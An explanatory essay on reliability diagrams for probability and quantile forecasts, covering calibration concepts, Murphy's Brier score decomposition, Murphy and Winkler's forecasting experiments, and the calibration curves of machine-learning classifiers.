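# Reliability diagrams for predicted quantiles and their origins

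## Probability forecasts, quantiles and calibration

A reliability diagram plots how often events occurred against the probabilities forecast for them, over many forecasts. If the two agree, the points lie on the diagonal. The diagram is best known from weather forecasting, where it is used to check statements such as "70% chance of rain". Statisticians have since extended it to forecasts of quantities, such as a temperature, the output of a solar plant or the number of deaths in an epidemic, where the forecaster gives several values and attaches a probability to each.

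Suppose a forecaster issues three quantiles for tomorrow's noon temperature: a 0.1-quantile of 12 degrees, a 0.5-quantile of 16 and a 0.9-quantile of 21. The forecaster gives probability 0.1 to a temperature of 12 degrees or lower, and the same probability to one above 21. The 0.5-quantile is the median, so the forecaster considers temperatures above and below 16 equally likely. The 0.9-quantile is five degrees above the median and the 0.1-quantile is four degrees below it, so the forecaster allows for slightly larger deviations on the warm side.

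### The vocabulary of a quantile forecast

The three numbers come from a whole predictive distribution. Its distribution function F gives the probability F(y) that the temperature is y or less. The quantile at level τ is the value x at which F(x) = τ, so here F(12) = 0.1. For counts, F rises in jumps and may skip τ, so the quantile is usually defined as the smallest value at which F is at least τ. If a forecaster gives probability 0.6 to zero deaths next week, zero is the quantile at every level up to 0.6.

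A central prediction interval lies between two quantiles and leaves equal probability below and above it. An interval with nominal probability β runs from the quantile at level (1 − β)/2 to the quantile at level (1 + β)/2. If the quantiles at levels 0.1 and 0.9 are 12 and 21 degrees, the range between them is an 80% interval.

Coverage is the observed counterpart of these probabilities. For n predicted quantiles x₁, …, xₙ at the same level τ, and outcomes y₁, …, yₙ, it is the share of outcomes at or below their quantile:

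coverage = (number of cases with yᵢ ≤ xᵢ) / n

If the temperature is at or below the predicted 0.1-quantile on 26 out of 200 days, the quantile's coverage is 0.13, compared with a nominal 0.1. For an interval, coverage is the share of outcomes inside it. According to *Post-processing of ensemble photovoltaic power forecasts with distributional and quantile regression methods* (2025), an interval can have perfect coverage while both of its ends are biased in the same direction. For example, if 2% of temperatures fall below the lower end of an 80% interval and 18% fall above the upper end, coverage is exactly 80%, but both ends are too low.

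The probability integral transform (PIT) reduces a predictive distribution F and its outcome y to one number, F(y). An outcome of 12 degrees has a PIT of 0.1. An outcome of 18 falls between the stated quantiles of 16 and 21 degrees, and its PIT is 0.66 if F is linear between them. When F is continuous and strictly increasing, an outcome lies at or below the τ-quantile exactly when its PIT is τ or less. Coverage is then right at every level if and only if the PIT values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, trace the transform back at least to Karl Pearson in 1933, though it came into use as a test of forecasts only in the 1980s and 1990s.

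The plain formula fails for counts because F(y) can take only a few values, so it cannot be uniform even for a perfect forecaster. In *Hierarchies of Calibration*, Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026) give the general version, which draws the PIT at random between the value of F just below y and its value at y. In the example where the forecast gives zero deaths a probability of 0.6, an outcome of zero receives a PIT drawn at random between 0 and 0.6.

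Forecasts can be calibrated without being precise. Sharpness, the term for this precision, is how concentrated the predictive distributions are, and is usually measured by the average width of their intervals. For example, an interval from 12 to 21 degrees has a width of 9 degrees. Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, so it can be measured before any outcome is known, whereas calibration, the agreement between forecasts and outcomes, requires both. Gneiting and colleagues' rule, which much of the field has adopted, is to maximise sharpness subject to calibration.

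A single penalty can take account of both. The pinball loss, or quantile score, for a predicted τ-quantile x and an outcome y is

(1 − τ)(x − y) if y ≤ x, and τ(y − x) if y > x.

If the forecast 0.9-quantile is 21 degrees, an outcome of 24 gives a loss of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, while an outcome of 18 gives a loss of 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. These unequal weights make the true quantile the best forecast. Raising the forecast x slightly increases the loss by 1 − τ per degree if the outcome is at or below x, and reduces it by τ per degree if the outcome is above x. The expected increase and decrease balance when the probability of an outcome at or below x is τ. A forecaster who wants a low average loss therefore has no reason to report anything but the quantile he or she believes in.

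### Why one outcome settles nothing

A temperature of 23 degrees tomorrow would not refute the forecast, which gave a 10% chance of exceeding 21. An observation of 16 degrees would not confirm it either, because it would also fit a rival forecast with quantiles of 5, 16 and 30 degrees. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF, 2007) explained in workshop slides about rain that a single probability forecast is neither completely right nor completely wrong unless the probability is 0% or 100%.

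Probability forecasts can be judged right or wrong only over a long series. Training material from UCAR, an American consortium for atmospheric research, uses the example of a forecast of a 50% chance of more than half an inch of rain. Over a long enough time and a large enough area, that much rain should fall in half of the cases with such a forecast. Quantiles work in the same way, except that their values may differ from day to day. The 0.1-quantile may be 12 degrees on Monday and 7 on Tuesday, but both days count when checking whether the temperature falls below the predicted quantile one time in ten.

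Ten days are far too few to judge calibration. If the forecaster's 0.1-quantiles are correct and the days are independent, the probability that exactly one of the ten temperatures, the ideal number, falls at or below its quantile is 0.39. If the quantiles are badly off, and each temperature has a 0.2 probability of falling at or below its quantile instead of 0.1, the probability of the same result is still 0.27.

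The check requires only the pairs of forecast and outcome. In 1984, the statistician Philip Dawid proposed that an assessment should rest on these pairs alone, whatever produced the forecasts. The same check therefore works for forecasts from an experienced meteorologist, a physical simulation or a machine-learning model.

### Calibration on average and calibration at each forecast value

Much of the literature, as *Ensemble size effects on conditional reliability estimates* (2026) notes, uses "calibration" and "reliability" as synonyms. For quantiles the idea comes in two strengths. Write X for the predicted τ-quantile, which varies from case to case, and Y for the outcome. The forecasts have unconditional calibration if

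P(Y ≤ X) = τ,

that is, if coverage is right on average over all cases. They have conditional calibration if

P(Y ≤ X | X) = τ,

where the bar means "among the cases that share this predicted value". Put differently, whenever the forecaster says 12 degrees, the actual 0.1-quantile of the temperatures on those days is 12. These equations assume that exact ties between forecast and outcome have probability zero. For counts, Wolffram (2025), in *Collaborative Disease Forecasting in Real-Time*, replaces the first with a pair of inequalities, P(Y < X) ≤ τ ≤ P(Y ≤ X), and treats the second likewise.

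Conditional calibration implies unconditional calibration, because if the share of outcomes at or below the quantile is right at every predicted value, it is also right on average. The reverse does not hold. Suppose a forecaster's 0.1-quantile is 12 degrees on half of the days and 4 degrees on the other half, and the temperature is at or below it on 5% of the 12-degree days and 15% of the 4-degree days. Average coverage is the correct 10%, but the quantile is too low on the 12-degree days and too high on the 4-degree days. For this reason *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts* (2025) treats unconditional calibration as a minimum requirement.

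Errors can cancel in the PIT as well. The meteorologist Thomas Hamill gave an example in 2001, which Gneiting and colleagues turned into a simulation. A chief forecaster assigns each day's forecast at random to one of three students. One student's distributions are half a unit too high, another's are half a unit too low, and the third's are too wide, with a variance of 1.69 instead of 1. Over 10,000 simulated days, the team's 50% intervals covered 50.9% of outcomes and its 90% intervals covered 89.5%. In theory, the team's coverage is off by no more than about 0.003 at any quantile level, so the team would almost certainly pass a check on average coverage even though every student's distributions are wrong.

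Auto-calibration is a still stronger requirement: among all cases with the same predictive distribution, the outcomes must follow that distribution. For a yes-or-no event, the forecast is a single probability, so the event must occur in 30% of the cases with a 30% forecast, and likewise for every other probability. For temperatures or other real-valued outcomes, Resin and colleagues call auto-calibration very difficult, if not impossible, to check, because a forecaster hardly ever issues the same full distribution twice. Conditional calibration of a single quantile is the workable compromise, since it groups cases by the predicted value of that quantile and ignores the rest of the distribution.

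### Calibrated and useless

A perfectly calibrated forecaster can still be uninformative. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2023) give the example of a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster says 100% before each rainy day and 0% before each dry one. Another says 50% every day. Both are calibrated, because it rains on half of the days with a 50% forecast, but only the first forecaster distinguishes rainy days from dry ones. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for none), is 0 for the first forecaster and 0.25 for the second.

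In Foster and Hart's example, a forecaster who says 75% before rainy days and 25% before dry ones is not calibrated, because it always rains after a 75% forecast and never after a 25% forecast. Yet that forecaster's Brier score is 0.0625, a quarter of that of the calibrated colleague who always says 50% (lower scores are better). Calibration alone is also poor evidence of expertise, because a suitable randomised procedure can produce calibrated forecasts in the long run whatever the weather does, with no knowledge of meteorology. Foster and Hart recall this theorem, which Foster and Rakesh Vohra published in 1998.

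The long-run-distribution forecaster, whom meteorologists call climatological, is the counterpart for quantities of the constant 50% forecast. For temperature, this forecaster issues the distribution of temperatures over past years, and it is the same every day. In the simulation by Gneiting and colleagues, each day has a state μ, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the outcome is normal with mean μ and variance 1. The ideal forecaster knows μ and issues the normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. The long-run forecaster ignores μ and always issues a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2, the sum of the two variances.

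| | Ideal forecaster | Long-run forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of 50% intervals | 51.2% | 51.3% |
| Coverage of 90% intervals | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Average width of 50% intervals | 1.35 | 1.91 |
| Average width of 90% intervals | 3.29 | 4.65 |
| Continuous ranked probability score | 0.56 | 0.78 |

The two forecasters have nearly the same coverage, but they differ in the widths of their intervals and in the score in the last row, which equals twice the pinball loss averaged over all quantile levels (lower is better). The difference matters to anyone who has to act on a particular day. The long-run forecaster's 0.9-quantile is always 1.81. Over the year as a whole, the outcome exceeds that value with the stated probability of 0.1, but on almost every single day the probability is different. On an ordinary day with μ = 1 it is 0.21, and on a day with μ = −1 it is about 0.002.

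Conditional calibration does not reveal this forecaster's weakness. The forecast never changes, so all cases share the same forecast and the conditional requirement reduces to the unconditional one. Gneiting and Resin (2022), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, point out that the constant forecast is ideal for someone with no information about the day, and it satisfies even auto-calibration. Finding the weakness requires looking at sharpness or at a score, which can be split into a part for miscalibration and a part for the ability to tell cases apart.

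### Three plots under one name

Three different graphs put these definitions to work.

| Plot | Horizontal axis | Vertical axis |
|---|---|---|
| Binary reliability diagram | predicted probability of an event | observed frequency of the event |
| Coverage diagram | quantile level τ, for many levels at once | observed share of outcomes at or below the predicted τ-quantile |
| Conditional quantile diagram | predicted τ-quantile, for one fixed level τ | actual τ-quantile of the outcomes among cases with that prediction |

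The left-hand column gives each plot its own name, but the literature calls all three reliability diagrams. UCAR uses the term for the binary plot. *Post-processing of ensemble photovoltaic power forecasts with distributional and quantile regression methods* uses it for the coverage diagram. Wolffram calls the coverage diagram a "coverage plot" and reserves "quantile reliability diagram" for the conditional quantile diagram, in line with the general definition by Gneiting and Resin.

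The axes are the safest way to tell the diagrams apart. In a coverage diagram, both axes run from 0 to 1, and the diagram shows unconditional calibration. In a conditional quantile diagram, both axes are in the units of the outcome, such as degrees or weekly deaths. It shows conditional calibration at one level, so a forecaster who issues 23 quantiles needs 23 diagrams. The binary diagram is easy to confuse with the coverage diagram because its axes also run from 0 to 1. However, its horizontal axis shows probabilities that the forecaster chose case by case, whereas the levels in a coverage diagram are fixed in advance.

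## Murphy and Winkler: the binned diagram and the split of the score

The binary reliability diagram is the simplest of the three plots, and much of the logic of the quantile versions comes from it. Allan Murphy, a meteorologist at the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Boulder, Colorado, and Robert Winkler, who worked on subjective probability at Indiana University's business school, contributed a good deal to it. They had plenty of forecasts to study, because the US National Weather Service began giving the public a probability of precipitation nationwide in 1965, and by the early 1970s its forecasters were stating such probabilities every day. Murphy and Winkler (1973), in *Subjective Probability Forecasting in the Real World*, remarked that meteorology was apparently still the only field with such a routine.

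### Drawing the binary diagram

The raw material is a list of past forecasts, with the probability stated each time and a record of whether the event happened. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, a review of the psychological and meteorological research, describe four steps from the list to the curve:

1. Collect many forecasts whose outcomes are known.
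2. Sort them into groups with equal or similar probabilities.
3. Work out the share of cases in each group in which the event happened.
4. Plot that share against the group's mean forecast.

Take a forecaster who has made 100 forecasts of rain and has only ever said 10%, 50% or 90%.

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Days with rain | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40 | 6 | 0.15 |
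| 0.5 | 30 | 15 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 |

The diagram has three points, and the middle one lies on the diagonal. The left-hand point is slightly above the diagonal, because rain fell more often than the forecaster said, and the right-hand point is well below it. The forecaster is overconfident, since the low probabilities are too low and the high ones too high.

If a forecaster uses only a few round numbers, the forecasts are already grouped. A computer model may never give the same probability twice, so the analyst has to choose ranges ("bins"), such as 0.60 to 0.69. The horizontal position of each point should then be the mean of the forecasts in its bin, not the bin's midpoint. If most of the forecasts between 0 and 0.1 are close to 0.02, and it rains in 2% of those cases, plotting the point at the midpoint, 0.05, would show an error the forecaster did not make. The choice of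 bins can also considerably change how the curve looks.

A good diagram also shows how many forecasts each group contains, either as numbers beside the points or as a small histogram below them. Without these counts, the reader cannot tell a point based on four forecasts, which can land almost anywhere, from one based on 400. The histogram also shows how often the forecaster departed from the long-run average, which the curve alone does not show.

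This works only if the forecaster and the analyst mean the same event. The Weather Service defined its probability of precipitation as an average over the points of the forecast area, but checked it at one official rain gauge. In *An Experiment in Probability Precipitation Forecasting*, an early technical note from the Weather Bureau's Philadelphia station, Stallard had already compared verification at a point with verification over an area. The difference matters because rain somewhere in a city is at least as likely as rain at any given gauge, and much more likely on a day of scattered showers.

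Murphy and Winkler tested whether forecasters distinguished the probability of rain at a single gauge from the probability of rain anywhere in the area. From November 1972 to March 1973, fourteen forecasters in St. Louis gave probabilities for five individual gauges and for the metropolitan area as a whole. The area probability was higher than the highest gauge probability on only 26 of 770 occasions. On 59 it was lower, although rain anywhere in the area must be at least as likely as rain at any one gauge. The forecasters seem to have understood the area probability poorly. Forecasts like these could lie on the diagonal of a reliability diagram for rain at a gauge and well above it for rain anywhere in the area.

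### Verification before 1973

Forecast verification is much older than the diagram. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) describes an argument that began in 1884, when J. P. Finley reported that more than 95% of his tornado forecasts for the central and eastern United States had been correct. A critic soon pointed out that a forecaster who never predicted a tornado would have scored even better, because tornadoes are so rare. Finley's forecasts said only "tornado" or "no tornado", so they gave no probability to compare with a frequency. In 1906 W. Ernest Cooke, the government astronomer for Western Australia, proposed that every weather prediction should include a number showing how confident the forecaster was in it.

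Psychologists were also comparing stated confidence with observed frequency, and no single person invented the comparison. Lichtenstein and colleagues list half a dozen names for agreement between the two, among them "realism of confidence", "external validity" and Murphy's "reliability". In 1961 Adams and Adams measured this agreement by the average vertical distance between the points and the diagonal, weighted by group size. For the 100 rain forecasts this distance is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.08.

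Meteorologists came to prefer squared distances because of their link to the Brier score, which Glenn Brier had proposed in 1950. For N forecasts with stated probabilities p and outcomes y (1 or 0), it is

B = (1/N) Σ (y − p)².

On a rainy day, the penalty is 0.01 for a 90% forecast of rain and 0.81 for a 10% forecast. The 100 forecasts have a score of 0.202. We can't tell from that score alone whether the forecaster is poorly calibrated or lacks information about the weather.

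### Murphy's split of 1973

To separate the two, start with one group of forecasts, in which the forecaster always says p and the event happens with frequency o. A share o of the cases costs (1 − p)² each, and the rest cost p². The average cost is

o(1 − p)² + (1 − o)p² = (p − o)² + o(1 − o).

The first term on the right is zero when the stated probability equals the frequency, but the second term remains. In the 90% group, the two terms are 0.04 and 0.21.

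Now average over all the groups. Group k contains n of the N forecasts (n varies with k), its stated probability is pₖ and its observed frequency is oₖ:

B = Σ (n/N)(pₖ − oₖ)² + Σ (n/N) oₖ(1 − oₖ).

For the 100 forecasts this is 0.013 + 0.189 = 0.202. The meteorologist Frederick Sanders published a split of this kind in 1963. Its weakness is that the second sum depends on the climate as well as on the forecaster. In a desert where it rains on 2% of days, someone who forecasts a 2% chance of rain every day gets a second sum of only 0.02 without being able to tell wet days from dry ones.

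Murphy removed the climate from that sum in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). Write ō for the overall frequency of the event, here 42 rainy days out of 100, or 0.42. The average of oₖ over all forecasts is ō, so the average of oₖ² is ō² plus the variance of the oₖ. Substituting this into the second sum gives

Σ (n/N) oₖ(1 − oₖ) = ō(1 − ō) − Σ (n/N)(oₖ − ō)²,

and the score becomes

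**B = reliability − resolution + uncertainty**, with

- reliability = Σ (n/N)(pₖ − oₖ)²
- resolution = Σ (n/N)(oₖ − ō)²
- uncertainty = ō(1 − ō).

The word "reliability" is awkward here, since a large value is bad. Many later authors call the first term miscalibration and the second discrimination.

| Stated probability | Share of forecasts | Observed frequency | Contribution to reliability | Contribution to resolution |
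|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.0010 | 0.0292 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.0019 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.0120 | 0.0235 |
| All | 1 | 0.42 | 0.0130 | 0.0546 |

Uncertainty is 0.42 × 0.58 = 0.2436, so the Brier score is 0.013 − 0.0546 + 0.2436 = 0.202. Nearly all of the miscalibration comes from the 90% forecasts. The 50% forecasts are perfectly calibrated but add almost nothing to resolution, because rain was about as common on those days as it was overall.

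Siegert considered Murphy's derivation lengthy and, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, reached the same result more briefly by comparing the scores of three sets of forecasts. The forecaster's own forecasts score 0.202. Replacing every stated probability with the frequency observed in its group, so that 0.9 becomes 0.7 and 0.1 becomes 0.15, improves the score to 0.189. A constant forecast of 0.42 scores 0.2436. Reliability is the first score minus the second, resolution is the third minus the second, and uncertainty is the third. Reliability is therefore how much the forecaster could have improved the score by relabelling the same forecasts in hindsight, with no new information about the weather.

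Siegert's version also shows that resolution depends on the analyst's choice of baseline. In a trial with 27 years of seasonal forecasts of European summer temperature, scored with the continuous ranked probability score, resolution was 0.079 kelvin against the constant long-run distribution and 0.043 kelvin against a simple forecast based on the previous summer's temperature. The constant baseline was easier to beat because the summers had been getting warmer, and the previous summer's temperature already reflected much of that warming. The reliability term was the same in both cases.

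The split is exact only if all the forecasts in a group are equal. Suppose the thirty 90% forecasts were really fifteen of 85%, with rain after 9 of them, and fifteen of 95%, with rain after 12. The mean forecast and the frequency are unchanged, so the point stays where it was and the three terms still add up to 0.202. But the actual Brier score is 0.1998, because the forecaster gave the higher probability to the group of days with more frequent rain. Siegert's score differences include this remainder in the reliability term.

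In *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, Bröcker (2008) proved that the same three-part split exists for every strictly proper score, not only squared error. A score is strictly proper if a forecaster can expect the best result only by stating their true belief. The proof covers events with any finite number of outcomes, and the pinball loss for quantiles has a corresponding split.

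### The three terms as distances

The Brier score is special in that its terms can be read off the diagram. Each point has a vertical distance to the diagonal and another to a horizontal line drawn at the overall frequency, 0.42. Reliability is the average of the squared distances to the diagonal, weighted by group size. Resolution is the same weighted average of the squared distances to the horizontal line. Uncertainty is the product of the line's distances from the bottom and the top of the diagram. It is largest, at 0.25, for an event that happens half of the time.

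The point for the 90% forecasts is 0.20 below the diagonal and 0.28 above the horizontal line. Because it is closer to the diagonal, these forecasts did better than a constant 42% would have, despite their overconfidence. The break-even height is halfway between the two lines, or 0.66 at a stated probability of 0.9. If all the points lie on the horizontal line, the forecasts have no resolution, and day-to-day changes in the forecast carry no information about rain.

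In 1974 Murphy proposed resolution minus reliability as a measure of skill. For the 100 forecasts it is 0.0416, which equals their advantage over the constant forecast. None of these numbers can replace the diagram, because squaring removes the sign of an error. A reliability of 0.013 could equally come from a forecaster who is too cautious. Lichtenstein and colleagues made this complaint about all the summary measures of calibration then available.

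### The Denver temperature experiment

A single probability is not enough to describe the uncertainty in a temperature forecast. In an experiment at the Weather Service's Denver office, Murphy and Winkler asked four forecasters, with between 18 and 31 years of experience, for what were in effect predicted quantiles, and then counted how often the temperature fell between them. *Credible Interval Temperature Forecasting* (Murphy and Winkler, 1974) gives the full results. The forecasters made a total of 254 forecasts of the next high and low temperatures whenever they were on public forecasting duty from August 1972 to March 1973. Temperatures were in whole degrees Fahrenheit.

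Two of the forecasters gave intervals with fixed probabilities, 50% and 75%, and chose the widths themselves. They first named the median, a temperature that the actual one was equally likely to exceed or not. Then they divided the range below the median into two equally likely parts and divided the lower part again in the same way. They did the same above the median, where they divided the upper part again. This gave quantiles at levels 0.125, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875. The 132 forecasts turned out as follows.

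| | Stated | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Below the 50% interval | 25% | 25.8% |
| Inside the 50% interval | 50% | 45.5% |
| Above the 50% interval | 25% | 28.8% |
| Below the 75% interval | 12.5% | 10.6% |
| Inside the 75% interval | 75% | 73.5% |
| Above the 75% interval | 12.5% | 15.9% |

These deviations are small. The chi-square statistics are 1.33 and 1.65, and rejecting calibration at the 5% level would take a value of about 6. The intervals were also much narrower than those derived from the previous five years of Denver temperatures. The 50% intervals averaged 6.2 degrees instead of 14.8, and the 75% intervals averaged 11.7 instead of 24.2. But with only 132 forecasts, 60 hits for the 50% intervals would not be surprising even if the true coverage were 40%.

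Some errors also cancelled in the totals. For forecasts about a day ahead, only 39.4% of temperatures fell inside the 50% intervals and 66.7% inside the 75% intervals. For forecasts about twelve hours ahead, the figures were 51.5% and 80.3%. The day-ahead intervals were probably too narrow, because the forecasters had made them only a quarter of a degree wider than the twelve-hour intervals at the 50% level and less than half a degree wider at the 75% level. Low temperatures were above the 50% interval 37.9% of the time, but the long-run intervals erred in the same direction, and Murphy and Winkler suspected that unusual weather was part of the cause.

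The other two forecasters also began with a median, but then stated the probability that the temperature would fall in an interval of fixed width around it, either 5 or 9 degrees. Across their 122 forecasts, they gave the 5-degree intervals an average probability of 0.60 and the 9-degree intervals 0.80. The temperature fell inside the 5-degree intervals only 46% of the time and inside the 9-degree intervals only 66% of the time.

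Because these probabilities varied from case to case, they can go into a binary reliability diagram. The 1973 report has the table for it. For the 9-degree intervals it amounts to this:

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Temperature inside | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 | 0 | 0.00 |
| 0.60 | 6 | 3 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 29 | 18 | 0.62 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 3 | 0.60 |
| 0.80 | 39 | 24 | 0.62 |
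| 0.85 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 0.90 | 20 | 15 | 0.75 |
| 0.95 | 4 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 1.00 | 13 | 12 | 0.92 |

Every point is below the diagonal. If the stated probabilities had been right, about 98 temperatures would have fallen inside their intervals, but only 80 did. This shortfall is more than four standard deviations if the cases are independent, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The points for 0.50 and 0.95 are based on only two and four forecasts, so they mean little by themselves.

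Murphy's split gives a reliability of 0.029, a resolution of 0.019 and an uncertainty of 0.226, for a Brier score of 0.236. (Murphy and Winkler report 0.47, twice as much, because Brier's original formula counts the event and its opposite separately.) Miscalibration worsened these forecasters' score more than telling easy days from hard ones improved it. Someone who had said 66% every time would have scored better, though nobody could have known that figure in advance.

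Comparing Brier scores for the 5-degree intervals can mislead, because the scores refer to different events. In Brier's original form, the forecasters scored 0.46, and intervals based only on past temperatures scored a much better 0.30. But a 5-degree interval around the long-run median rarely contains the day's temperature, and its average probability was only 0.23. Uncertainty is low for rare events, so the score for these intervals was bound to be low too. Murphy and Winkler gave essentially this explanation and did not count the result against the forecasters.

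The fixed-width forecasters knew the weather at least as well as their colleagues, whose forecasts were calibrated, but were overconfident because they gave their intervals too high a probability. The fixed-width forecasters' medians missed by 3.6 degrees on average, against about 4.0 for their colleagues. Their 5-degree intervals contained 46% of temperatures, about as many as the colleagues' 50% intervals, which were a degree wider, but the fixed-width forecasters had given theirs a probability of 60%. One of the two also set medians that were 1.5 degrees too low on average, but the other had almost no bias and was about as overconfident on the 5-degree intervals.

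The most likely explanation is how the questions were asked. Choosing between two equally attractive bets is easier than deciding whether an interval deserves 70% or 80%, and Peterson, Snapper and Murphy had earlier found that judgments at unequal odds were harder to make. The variable-width forecasters also had instructions to review their answers. In a sample dialogue in those instructions, an imaginary forecaster with a 50% interval of 84 to 94 degrees realises he would rather bet on the temperature falling outside it, and widens it to 83 to 95. The experimenter in the dialogue remarks that people occasionally set the outer limits too close together when they first make such judgments.

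This remains a conjecture, because a different pair of forecasters used each format, and any difference in the results could come from the people rather than the formats. Having each forecaster use both formats would have been a better test. Asking for quantiles also doesn't prevent overconfidence in general. In the other studies that Lichtenstein and colleagues reviewed, between 20% and 50% of true values fell outside the range from the 0.01-quantile to the 0.99-quantile, when only 2% should have. They could not say whether the weather forecasters did better because of training, experience, the special instructions or the nature of temperature.

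### The 1977 paper

Authors often cite Murphy and Winkler (1977), *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, for reliability diagrams. This seven-page empirical paper reports results from operational and experimental programmes in the United States that forecast the occurrence of precipitation and the daily maximum and minimum temperatures. Murphy and Winkler concluded that weather forecasters could make both kinds of forecast reliably. The algebra for splitting the score is in Murphy's 1973 paper, and the two papers are easy to mix up because explanations of the diagram mention both.

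It was influential because it gave evidence that people doing an ordinary job could make calibrated forecasts. Bröcker cites it for the meaning of "reliable", and Dawid opened *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* with it to show that subjective probability forecasting was well established among meteorologists. *Diagnostic verification of probability forecasts*, a later analysis of the Weather Service's precipitation forecasts, found them relatively well calibrated and better than the baseline, but somewhat lacking in resolution. In Murphy's terms, the points were close to the diagonal but not as far from the horizontal line as one would like.

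### The joint distribution of forecasts and outcomes

Murphy and Winkler (1987), in *A general framework for forecast verification*, took a step back from individual scores and curves. They based verification on the joint distribution of forecasts and observations, that is, on how often each combination of the two occurs. For the 100 rain forecasts, six numbers are enough:

| Stated probability | Rain | No rain | Total |
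|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6 | 34 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| 0.9 | 21 | 9 | 30 |
| Total | 42 | 58 | 100 |

The Brier score, its three terms and the reliability diagram all follow from this table. Only the order of the days is lost. Writing f for the forecast and x for the outcome, there are two ways to take the joint distribution apart:

p(f, x) = p(x | f) p(f) and p(f, x) = p(f | x) p(x).

Murphy and Winkler call the first the calibration–refinement factorisation, which splits the table row by row. The factor p(x | f) is the frequency of rain after each forecast, plotted as the curve in the reliability diagram. The factor p(f) is how often the forecaster used each probability, plotted as the histogram below the curve. A diagram without the histogram therefore shows only one of the two factors.

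The second, the likelihood–base rate factorisation, works by columns. Of the 42 rainy days, half had a 90% forecast and 14% had a 10% forecast. Of the 58 dry days, 16% had a 90% forecast and 59% had a 10% forecast. The base rate p(x), the share of days with rain, is 42%. This factorisation shows how much the forecasts differed between rainy and dry days. It would be the same if the forecasts had been the words "unlikely", "possible" and "likely", whereas calibration depends on the numbers the forecaster chose.

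Neither factorisation requires a yes-or-no event. The forecast f can be a predicted 0.9-quantile of tomorrow's temperature, and x the temperature itself. Then p(x | f) is the distribution of temperatures on days with the same predicted value, and it determines whether the forecast is conditionally calibrated.

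## Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana: diagnosing classifiers by the shape of the curve

Murphy and Winkler's forecasters meant their numbers as probabilities, but many machine-learning classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories, compute scores between 0 and 1 that only look like probabilities. In *Predicting Good Probabilities With Supervised Learning*, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005) drew binary reliability diagrams for ten kinds of classifier. The curves bent in characteristic ways because of how each classifier works, and the researchers could often correct the scores with a curve fitted to past results.

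### The experiment

The two Cornell computer scientists used eight yes-or-no problems from areas including letter recognition, forest cover, particle physics and medicine. The share of "yes" cases ranged from 3% to 53%. They trained every classifier on 4,000 cases, fitted the corrections on 1,000 others and tested the results on between 4,366 and 35,222 more. With so many test cases, chance affects the points much less than it did in the Denver experiment.

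| Classifier | How it reaches its score | Typical curve |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees and boosted stumps (trees with one split) | weighted vote of trees trained in sequence, each concentrating on earlier mistakes | sigmoid (S-shaped) |
| Support vector machines (SVMs) | distance from a boundary that keeps the two classes as far apart as possible | sigmoid |
| Random forests | average of many trees, grown on random samples of cases and features | diagonal or weak sigmoid |
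| Naive Bayes | product of the evidence from each feature | inverted sigmoid |
| Bagged trees | average of trees grown on random samples of cases | close to the diagonal |
| Neural networks and logistic regression | weighted sums passed through a logistic function | close to the diagonal |

The other two were single decision trees and memory-based learning, which predicts from the most similar past cases. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana trained many versions of each classifier, such as neural networks of different sizes, and drew the diagram for the version with the best calibration before or after correction. Any remaining bend is therefore unlikely to come from poor settings, but a curve close to the diagonal may make the method look slightly better calibrated than it is.

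They credited the diagram to the statisticians Morris DeGroot and Stephen Fienberg, who had published on the comparison of forecasters in 1982. They did not cite Murphy or Winkler. Later machine-learning papers sometimes cite the 2005 paper as the source of the diagram, as Gómez-Gálvez, Olenyi and colleagues (2026) do in *Socrates Loss*. Meteorologists heard about the work early, when Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2005) presented a version of their paper with the same title at the annual meeting of the American Meteorological Society on 10 January 2005. That version covered seven kinds of classifier and seven problems, with 2,000 trained models per problem.

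### Why boosted trees give a sigmoid

The score of a boosted classifier is the weighted share of its trees that vote "yes". The event need not happen in 70% of the cases with a 70% vote. In the diagrams, the event's frequency was higher than the score when the score was high and lower when the score was low, so the scores are underconfident when read as probabilities. The curve is therefore S-shaped, lying below the diagonal on the left and above it on the right.

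*Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting* (2012), a companion paper that Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana first presented in 2005, examines the cause. AdaBoost, the standard boosting procedure, pushes the vote toward a clear margin for the correct class on every training case. Each new tree concentrates on the difficult cases near the boundary between the classes, which makes the vote on easy cases less one-sided. As Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana went from 1 to 1,024 rounds of boosting on the forest-cover problem, the scores moved away from 0 and 1 and collected on either side of the boundary.

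The sigmoid appeared on seven of the eight problems. On the eighth, the best version had stopped after only four rounds of boosting, and more rounds produced a sigmoid there too.

Support vector machines also maximise a margin, and their curves looked similar. Their raw scores can be any number, so Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana had to rescale them before drawing the "uncorrected" diagram, setting the lowest score to 0 and the highest to 1. A single extreme case can then squeeze all the others towards the middle, so part of the bend may come from the rescaling. In the companion paper, they call this a poor way to scale the scores and use it only as a baseline.

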